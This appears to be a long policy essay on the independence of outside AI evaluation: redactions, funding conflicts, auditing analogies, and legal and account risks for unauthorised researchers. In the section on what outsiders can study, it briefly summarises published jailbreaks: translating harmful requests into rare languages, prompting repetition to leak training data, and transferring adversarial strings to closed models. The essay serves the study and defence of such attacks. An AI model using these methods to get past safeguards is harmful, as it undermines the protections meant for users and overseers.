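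She gives several reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety work mostly from what they publish, since sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Outside scientists also stand to gain much less than company employees from faster development, so they may weigh speed against safety differently. And if evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, so a company can get away with choosing the friendly one.

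Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach described its methods but left out its prompts and code, and she still thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The November study falls well short of that standard.

Her first reason conflicts with Anthropic's, because she wants competitors to learn from the evidence and Anthropic is afraid they will. The conflict is smaller when the evidence concerns safeguards, because a rival that copies a better monitor makes everyone a little safer. It is much harder to avoid in a study of research speed, where the most informative facts may be the ones that would help a rival speed up its research. Anthropic therefore has a better case for redacting the November study than a lab would have for redacting a report on its failed safeguards.

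Kalkar and colleagues argue more generally that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators, and that evaluation on the companies' terms encourages people to see it as a service to developers. This seems too harsh on METR, which published a conclusion about the speed of Anthropic's research that is not reassuring. But the danger is real for a future evaluator, who may have less of a reputation to protect and need the access more.

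### Whether disclosing a redaction is enough

METR accepts redactions as long as it can state its main conclusions and tell readers whether those conclusions depended significantly on hidden evidence. But it says the redactions in the November study still left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Disclosure works well when a redaction removes only a detail. If an evaluator reports that a monitor missed 8 of 50 staged attacks and the company removes the name of the software, readers lose very little. Disclosure works much less well when the conclusion is a judgment drawn from ambiguous evidence, as it partly was at Anthropic, because readers know that something important is missing but can't correct for it.

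An evaluator also judges what is important by her own research question. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only if it was highly relevant to the conclusions about risk, and the companies removed some interesting details without any note. For example, a sentence about staff feeling pressured to approve an agent's work might add nothing to METR's conclusions about rogue deployments. If a company removed it, a researcher who studies working conditions would never learn that it had been there.

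A statement about a redaction's effect does not establish that the redaction was justified. In an earlier case, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

Disclosure did have one useful effect in November, giving other people a reason to ask questions. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off,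 and one that we continue to assess".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety. He also made a narrower argument, which is harder to dismiss, that a good reason not to publish something is not necessarily a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. In the United States, Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

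Anthropic has already shown the material to METR. It could reasonably worry that each additional reader increases the risk of leaks, but it could let a few more people read the material on its own equipment under similar terms. Another evaluator or a government institute could then say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were no wider than necessary. Readers still could not check the evidence themselves, but they would no longer depend on one organization's interpretation. Byrne's committee would probably need technical help to interpret training metrics, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety, would be an obvious source.

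## Who pays for outside evaluation and research

Outside evaluators need salaries, even if they can publish whatever they like, and ethics researchers need grants and enough access to a model to study it. Much of this support comes from the labs or from people who made their money in AI. The support can influence research even when nobody edits a report, because researchers usually have some idea of what would please a funder and what would end the relationship.

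### Fees, grants and other support

Evaluators depend on a lab most obviously when it pays them for a particular evaluation. They want to be hired again, and the lab can go to someone more lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies ended up giving top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

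Grants usually leave the researcher free to publish, but the funder chooses the subject. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. It also supported a three-year, $1 million project at Duke University on teaching AI to predict people's moral judgments. Neither grant would have paid for a study of the workers who label OpenAI's data.

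Anthropic's fellows spend several months on safety research, mentored by the company's staff, and some later take jobs there. This is a good way to train people, but a fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to avoid the projects her mentors would find most awkward.

Labs also give researchers free use of their models, which can be worth a lot. In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, the AI agents that did the analysis cost about $400,000. An evaluator who had to pay for all her own model use might run fewer tests. Sharing staff and offices with a lab also makes researchers dependent on it. A university researcher with a part-time post at a lab, or an evaluator working on a lab's equipment, would have to reorganize her work if the company ended the arrangement.

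The prospect of a job may matter more than any of these, since labs can pay far more than universities and nonprofits. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one evaluator on METR's November study of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR had filled in a checklist from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluation. One question on it is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors, and METR could truthfully answer no.

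Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently told readers more than that question required. AEF-1's general rule about disclosing potential conflicts might also lead a careful evaluator to mention job talks, but a less careful one could complete the checklist without mentioning them.

Evaluators have a financial interest in regulation too. A law requiring outside evaluation of every frontier model would create customers for them, which gives them a reason to emphasize danger, even though the hope of repeat business encourages them to play it down. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could warn that AI in general needs much more testing and still go easy on the company that hired her.

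### Accenture, METR and Goodfire

Three of the organizations now evaluating frontier labs from inside have very different finances.

| | Accenture | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of organization | Large consultancy | Nonprofit | Company with private investors |
| Source of money | Anthropic pays it directly for evaluation | Donations and a small government contract | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025 |
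| Other ties to the labs | Uses Claude and helps clients adopt it; has a similar partnership with OpenAI | Access and free model use from several labs | Helps OpenAI monitor and debug training |
| What it might lose after a harsh report | Evaluation fees and other business | Access, free model use and cooperation | A close working relationship with OpenAI |

Anthropic announced the Accenture contract on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. For comparison, METR reported about $71 million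 in funding commitments over six months in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. This is unusually candid, but Anthropic doesn't need a law to start a pooled fund. It could put its evaluation money into an independent trust and invite other labs to contribute.

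Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the evaluation fee. In December 2025, the two companies formed a business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. TechInformed reports that Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff on the model and give tens of thousands of developers Anthropic's coding tool. Stanciuc calls Accenture's deployment of the tool the largest. If Faculty discovered that Claude agents sometimes hide mistakes in financial records, publishing the finding would embarrass Anthropic and also make it harder for Accenture's consultants to persuade a bank to use Claude.

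The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluation the same day as the Accenture announcement. The signatories wrote that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab and should accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the first condition. Its experience with business customers doesn't make it independent, though that experience is probably an advantage, as Anthropic says, because many evaluators know little about how a bank or a hospital uses a model.

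Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both makes Accenture less dependent on either lab, but gives it a broader interest in companies continuing to buy AI.

METR has stricter rules. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and says it has never taken funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. Labs do give it free use of their models through what METR calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text that labs charge for).

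METR used to be more flexible about funding. Its founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to donations from lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed these donations and free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. She also said that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, especially because AI companies were paying so much. An independent evaluator that refuses the labs' money may therefore lose good candidates to the companies it evaluates.

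Transluce, which is also working inside OpenAI, has a different funding policy. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from unrestricted donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from unrestricted donations by OpenAI employees. These figures exclude donations from people who had already left a developer when they gave. Transluce may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses the payment, but it had accepted none by November 2026.

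Donations from many employees are probably safer than a contract, because no executive can cancel them all after a bad report. But more than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people whose finances may depend on the success of two labs. Most of that money came from employees of OpenAI's main competitor, so a reader could suspect bias in either direction. Transluce publishes the figures, so readers can take this into account.

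Goodfire also has ties to competing labs. Its findings at OpenAI will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but does not expressly bar a lab from controlling an evaluator that assesses a competitor. He found no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

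Charitable donors can shape an evaluator's work too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces links between AI investors, charities associated with effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways to do good) and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Staff also move between these organizations and the labs. He compares the arrangement to an environmental inspector funded by a foundation that oil companies had made rich.

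The comparison is fair as a test of public trust, but links between organizations don't prove that anyone changed a finding. METR, for example, has publicly disagreed with Anthropic over an important safety threshold. There may be stronger evidence that funders influence which subjects get studied. A foundation that worries mainly about human extinction will tend to pay for tests of sabotage and loss of control, so an evaluator can be fully independent of the labs and still have no money to study bias or emotional dependence.

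### Evidence that funding affects research

Most studies of AI researchers have measured how common industry money is, which is much easier than measuring how it affects their work. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding the study could identify had received money from large technology companies. The figure leaves out faculty who disclosed nothing, and it doesn't show whether those who took the money reached different conclusions.

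*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), by Bak-Coleman and three colleagues, examines social media research published in top journals. About half of it had industry ties that would normally call for disclosure, such as earlier funding or employment, and most of those ties went undisclosed. The researchers with ties also tended to write less about the effects of platform-wide features. This fits the idea that money shapes the research agenda, but companies may simply have preferred to work with people who were already interested in other questions.

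Experiments with financial auditors give better evidence about cause. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a test in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the others imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was on average about 30% more likely to approve the accounts. No real fee was at stake, so imagining the company as a client was apparently enough to affect their judgment.

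AI evaluation leaves at least as much room for this kind of bias. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. An honest evaluator who wanted to please a client could choose the method that best suited the client and believe it was the best one.

Selling other services to the same client adds to the pressure. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Nobody has shown that the other work caused Andersen's failures, but after Enron collapsed, Congress thought the risk serious enough to bar auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Accenture does a similar combination of work for Anthropic.

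### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems commissioned from professional mathematicians. The best models could solve less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. That same day, Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper to say that OpenAI had supported the work.

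Many of the mathematicians had not known this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set for its own checks. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and admitted it should have negotiated harder to be able to tell the contributors.

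There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. But even without training on the answers, a lab that can see the problems can use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide which skills need work. Either would make the model's score a worse measure of its general mathematical ability.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The earlier score may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had released a different version of the model, and the two tests used different sets of problems and probably different amounts of computing power. Readers in December still had good reason to want to know who had paid for the test and who had seen the answers.

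Earlier disclosure would have been easy and would have solved part of the problem. The mathematicians learned of OpenAI's role only after they had handed over their math problems. Had they known sooner, some might have refused to contribute, and others might have asked for a written promise about training.

### The 2020 Facebook election studies

Meta, then called Facebook, did much more to protect the independence of the outside academics it worked with to study its platforms' effects on the 2020 American election. It paid for the research but not for the academics' time. The team registered its plans before analyzing the data. The lead academics had final say over the papers' content, and Meta could not block results simply because it disliked them.

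The company also let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the project as an independent rapporteur. When the first four papers came out in July 2023, he judged the research rigorous and ethical but said the project should not be a model for future work between industry and universities. He called it "independence by permission". Meta's employees handled the raw data, and they knew far more than the academics about what data existed.

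One of the experiments showed the problem with relying on conditions the company controls. The researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no significant effect on political polarization. But Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election to reduce misinformation. In a 2024 response, Bagchi and colleagues found that algorithmic feeds contained less news from untrustworthy sources while the measures were in force. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithm, and its result might not apply to the normal one.

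The academics' right to publish could not protect them from this, because Meta controlled the product they were studying. A psychologist working inside an AI lab would have the same problem if the lab made its chatbot more cautious with lonely users during her visit. She could report her results freely and still give a misleading picture of how the chatbot behaved the rest of the year.

### Separating payment from control

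Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. An oversight body would decide which organizations are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would then collect compulsory fees from the companies, assign an evaluator to each job and pay for the work in stages. A company could object that the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not request a more lenient one. The evaluator would not earn more for a favorable result or for finding extra failures.

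The best test of this idea comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state regulator on 473 plants. Some plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

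Auditors under the usual system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Those under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence that the usual system corrupted the audits. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payments and repeat measurements together, so it can't separate their effects.

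AI evaluation would be harder to reform in this way. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is hiding a goal, whereas an inspector can check a smoke reading by measuring at the chimney again. Few organizations can do the work, too. If only three could assess deception, a lab would soon know all of them well, and each would expect to deal with the lab again. A pooled fund should therefore also pay to train new evaluators, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, and to repeat some important tests.

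A voluntary fund would be easier to set up but weaker. Meta started the trust for its Oversight Board with $130 million for six years and could not take the money back. This prevents Meta from suddenly punishing the board by withdrawing that money, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta for later funding. Several labs paying into one trust would spread this risk, though they might all become less willing to contribute after a critical report.

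Mixing industry and public money can work. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded by the American government and the motor industry, while independent committees manage and review its research. Industry groups had disputed two studies linking air pollution to early death, but the institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed them. One result doesn't prove that the institute is always impartial, but a body under the industry's control would have been unlikely to publish it.

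If outside evaluation relied only on public money, it would no longer depend on labs for funding, but it would depend on political priorities. These can change quickly, as they did when the US government refocused its testing center on national security. Kalkar and colleagues warn that salary caps and funding restrictions can also make government bodies less effective. Charging labs compulsory fees would be a compromise. Drug companies, for instance, pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but the agency decides whether a drug reaches the market. Some of the money would need to be set aside for ethics research on social harms, because neither the labs nor a security agency is likely to put them first.

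Regular rotation could keep evaluators from growing too close to a lab, and it can be limited to the team's lead. American rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years, but the audit firm can stay. A similar rule would suit AI evaluation, because a new lead evaluator could question old assumptions while the rest of the team still remembered how the lab's monitoring worked. Five years is probably too long, though, since a lab may release several generations of models in that time.

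Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, and evaluators can adopt it immediately. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months, while the AEF-1 question covers only current employment. It could be extended to recent jobs and consulting. Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI and later worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered the company, but his former job doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. He had left with complaints about OpenAI, so a reader might suspect him of being too harsh instead of too lenient. A former employee may also know better than anyone what to look for, so disclosing the connection makes more sense than automatically excluding him.

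Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it and can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help people guess the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An evaluator negotiating for a job at the lab she is assessing should therefore leave the assessment, even if she has told everyone about the negotiations. Labs could make such cases rarer by agreeing not to recruit anyone currently evaluating them.

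## Research done without the lab's permission

A researcher can study a chatbot on the market without an invitation or a contract from the lab. She can open an account, ask whatever she likes and publish the answers without showing the lab a draft. The lab still has some power over her, because it writes the terms of her account, can close it, and decides when to replace the model.

### What outsiders can study

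The simplest method is to change one detail in a prompt and compare the answers. Someone who suspects a chatbot of racial bias could ask it to rate the same job application 500 times under a name common among white Americans and 500 times under one common among Black Americans. Software can send all 1,000 requests through an API in an afternoon. Such comparisons can be very persuasive, as the Gender Shades audit of face analysis products showed in 2018.

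*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in released models. In one of the listed studies, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. In another, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. So outsiders can occasionally learn some of what is in a model's training data from its answers, but they can't choose which part.

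Outside researchers can do much more with a model when they can download its weights. A researcher can run the model on her own equipment, read its activations, retrain it and keep the same version for years, without an account that the developer could suspend. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as offering the weights of their frontier models, and Google and xAI as offering only those of less advanced models. It listed no downloadable model from Anthropic or OpenAI, but OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss the following month.

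The model a researcher can download may not be the one she wants to know about. Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that broke their safeguards, then tried the same strings on closed models. The strings worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. A flaw in an open model is therefore a good reason to test a closed one, but it isn't evidence that the closed one shares it.

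Users can also give researchers their own conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they wrote, and gathered about a million conversations in a collection called WildChat. Unlike invented prompts, these contain what people actually say to a chatbot. But people who accept such an offer aren't typical users, and someone who has become painfully dependent on a chatbot may be especially unwilling to share those conversations.

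Researchers can't use any of these methods to learn how common a problem is among all users, or which decision in training caused it. Longpre and colleagues point out that even a refusal is ambiguous, because a filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the website may have cut the answer off.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

To find out whether a safeguard works, a researcher usually has to try to break it, but the labs' terms often forbid this. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans soliciting methods of suicide, and it bans jailbreaking without the company's prior authorization. A researcher checking whether Claude would give suicide methods to a distressed teenager would have to ask for them, so on a strict reading the test breaks the rules. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the researcher, limit her use or close her account.

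Longpre and colleagues knew of public-interest researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. The exception is an artist whom the image generator Midjourney suspended repeatedly while he was documenting what he called its plagiarism. Midjourney later warned users who infringe copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

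These accounts can't show how common suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues gathered them through informal discussions among themselves and with people they work with, and the accounts leave out anyone who was too worried to begin. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. This helps researchers while it lasts, but enforcement could tighten, and losing an account can end several projects at once.

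Automated enforcement can also catch people who have broken no rule. In October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a well-known security researcher, @log4j, for "cyber abuse" after he used its tools to examine the software in his own Samsung television. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) that OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologized. VPNLab reports in *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) that other users received warnings or lost accounts, and that an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental".

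He wasn't studying OpenAI's models, but a system that mistakes a man taking apart his television for an attacker would probably have trouble recognizing a jailbreak study too. A graduate student without his following might have waited longer than 11 days. VPNLab adds that some people who examine their own devices are moving to open models they can run at home, but that doesn't help someone studying ChatGPT.

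### Changing models, cost and access programs

Labs also update their products while people are studying them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Labs often let API users choose a dated version of a model, but they eventually retire each version. After that, nobody can repeat experiments on it, and the lab can say that any flaws researchers found no longer exist.

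Large studies can be expensive. If a long conversation costs 60 cents to run, a psychologist who needs 2,000 conversations with each of two public versions of a chatbot would spend $2,400. Anthropic and OpenAI give some researchers free credits, but usually no more than $1,000.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* explains that the company reviews applications once a month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't reply to the people it turns down. Anthropic gives credits only for AI safety and alignment topics it considers a high priority, so a study of racial bias might not qualify. OpenAI's topics include fairness and effects on society, but it reviews applications only every three months and may take another four weeks to deliver credits, so someone who applies in April might start in July.

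Neither program exempts researchers from the usage rules, but Anthropic considers exemptions for people who already work closely with one of its employees. The employee can ask for approval internally. This is convenient for the company because a colleague can vouch for the researcher, but it favors people with friends at the lab. Longpre and colleagues had already heard complaints that OpenAI's programs worked this way.

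OpenAI is much more generous to scientists who want to use AI for their own research. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promised free access for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected institutions.

### Legal risk and the copyright request

A lab could also sue a researcher, and Longpre and colleagues discuss two American laws it might use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Courts have had little opportunity to decide how either law applies to someone who gets around a chatbot's safeguards with an unusual question.

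The legal risk is probably small for a careful academic, but it is real. OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to produce evidence for its copyright lawsuit. Fear of a lawsuit can also stop research. Ars Technica reported in 2023 that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them.

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). A chatbot that gives Black applicants lower ratings, for example, may have no security flaw.

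In June 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 for research on bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress rejected the request in October 2024 on the office's advice. The office agreed that the research was important, but concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' terms of service and control of accounts, which an exemption would not change. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. The office considers exemptions every three years, so researchers can try again in the round that ends in 2027.

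The office had a point, because an exemption would have removed one possible legal claim, but a lab could still have closed the researcher's account.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues deal with these two problems separately. Under the legal safe harbor they propose, a company would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorized and waive any terms that forbid it. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, because it might then withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

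However, a company can't promise that prosecutors won't charge a researcher. Generating sexual images of children may be a crime even when it is done to test a filter, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to write rules for such tests.

The proposed technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, even when the findings might hurt its interests. It could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or it could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

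More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting these protections. The paper's comparison of seven companies shows why the signers thought them necessary. All seven restricted how people could use their models, but only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a process for appealing a penalty. Only OpenAI and Meta gave the public any access beyond a model's outputs. None had a complete legal safe harbor for research on flaws other than security problems.

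OpenAI came closest. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its protection to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. This is a useful example of outside influence because the researchers had no contract with OpenAI and no power over it, but changing a policy page required little of the company.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer had comprehensive protections. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbors to California's government in June 2025.

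### The labs' rules in 2026

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI's promise about legal action comes from the July 2024 version of its bounty rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking from an ordinary account | Forbidden without prior authorization | Usage policies apply to safety researchers too |
| Public bug bounty | Excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers | Excludes jailbreaks but covers some other safety problems, such as hijacked agents |
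| Bounty for jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 for methods that reveal dangerous biological information | Occasional private campaigns, including one on biology |
| Promise not to take legal action | Covers security research that Anthropic alone judges to be in good faith | Also covers research on model behavior that follows the bounty rules |
| Help for researchers with account trouble | Possible exemption in advance for close collaborators of staff | Appeal through the help center |

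Anthropic's position is slightly contradictory. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't protect adversarial testing of its models, yet the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks. It even has a public form for reporting jailbreaks that work across many dangerous biological questions. A researcher who fills it in may be telling the company that she broke its rules. Anthropic may never punish anyone for this, but it could easily promise that in the policy.

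A researcher could apply to a lab's paid program instead. Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program gives accepted participants free use of a model for testing. In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounty. Secrecy makes sense for a method that could help someone build a weapon, but a researcher who joins gives up the freedom to publish that she had as an ordinary user.

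Recent information on Google and Meta is less complete. In the 2024 comparison, Google had no safe harbor or researcher-access program. Meta's safe harbor covered only security and privacy problems and applied at Meta's discretion, although researchers could download its models. Google started a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, but it also excludes jailbreaks.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is a standard promise that any company can adopt. It commits the company to waive conflicting terms, take no legal action against the researcher and speak up for her if someone else sues. It doesn't explicitly protect her account. The statement defines good-faith research as work that mainly promotes the safety or security of a system or its users. That might exclude a study of how a hiring tool treats applicants, because they don't use the tool.

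In May 2026, Anthropic's public bounty page on HackerOne had a blank entry for this safe harbor. Adopting the safe harbor would be an easy improvement, especially if Anthropic added a promise about accounts.

### Reporting a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the people who can fix a flaw, gives them time to do so and then publishes. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak its training data, then waited 90 days before publishing. In a bug bounty, a company pays for reports of the kinds of problems it has chosen to cover. A researcher can do both, but she doesn't need a bounty to disclose a flaw, and a bounty may restrict what she can publish.

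Bounties work best for ordinary software bugs. If an attacker can read other people's messages by changing a web address, an engineer can reproduce the problem, fix the code and check that the fix works. OpenAI explained in its 2024 rules that model safety problems are different because they aren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A chatbot might encourage a delusion in 2 conversations out of 100, and the lab might have to retrain it to reduce that to 1.

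Such a flaw can easily fall outside a bounty's rules. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that don't count as security flaws. To qualify, an attack that hijacks someone's agent must work at least half the time. This is a reasonable way to screen out flukes, but a similar rule for mental health would exclude a response that harmed one distressed user in 50. OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if it can take specific steps to fix them.

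Several companies' models may also share the same flaw. Anthropic asks people who find a security problem affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a standard report form, broader disclosure programs with legal protection, and a center to pass reports to every affected company. The center would particularly help a small team that has found a problem in ten chatbots and knows nobody at the companies that make them.

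Ethics researchers shouldn't automatically copy the 90-day delay. Its purpose is to stop attackers from using a flaw before the company fixes it. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, publishing that wouldn't help attackers, and Swahili speakers would benefit from knowing right away. Giving the lab a week to point out mistakes in the research would be fair.

### Independence and the risk of misuse

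Researchers who work without a lab's permission choose their own questions, and the lab can't edit their conclusions. There are also far more of them than a lab could invite, so they can try a model in languages and situations that nobody at the lab has considered. Their work varies in quality, but other outsiders can often repeat an experiment they doubt, which they can't do when the evidence is inside a lab.

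Labs worry that an attacker could pose as a researcher. Someone asking for help with a virus might be testing the safeguards or might want the virus, and the first few messages could look identical. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection they propose depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterward, so a person who hid a flaw and used it to commit fraud would get no protection.

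That answer works well for most research but less well for biological weapons, because a review afterward comes too late if the model has already given someone dangerous instructions. For those subjects, it seems right to vet people first. Anthropic already lets some users apply for looser safeguards through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It could offer a similar program for psychologists who need to ask Claude about suicide, where the danger would usually be much smaller.

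Labs also worry about competitors copying their models, and Anthropic bans training an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. The ban might apply to a sociologist who trains a small program to sort Claude's answers by political slant. An exception for research tools that don't compete with Claude would solve this while adding little risk of copying.

A promise not to sue good-faith researchers should cover nearly every subject, because it gives attackers little help. Labs have more reason to be careful about exempting accounts from their safeguards, but when they close an account, they should still explain why and offer a prompt appeal.

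### Ethics questions that suit this route

Research without a lab's permission works best when the harm shows up in a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. Researchers can test whether the chatbot stereotypes people, gives worse advice in some languages, favors one side in politics, or flatters users who are plainly wrong. These tests rarely require a jailbreak, so researchers are less likely to lose their accounts. They can also repeat the tests after each update.

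Emotional dependence is harder to study this way. A psychologist can ask volunteers for their conversations and interview them over several months. This could show that some people are being harmed, but not how many.

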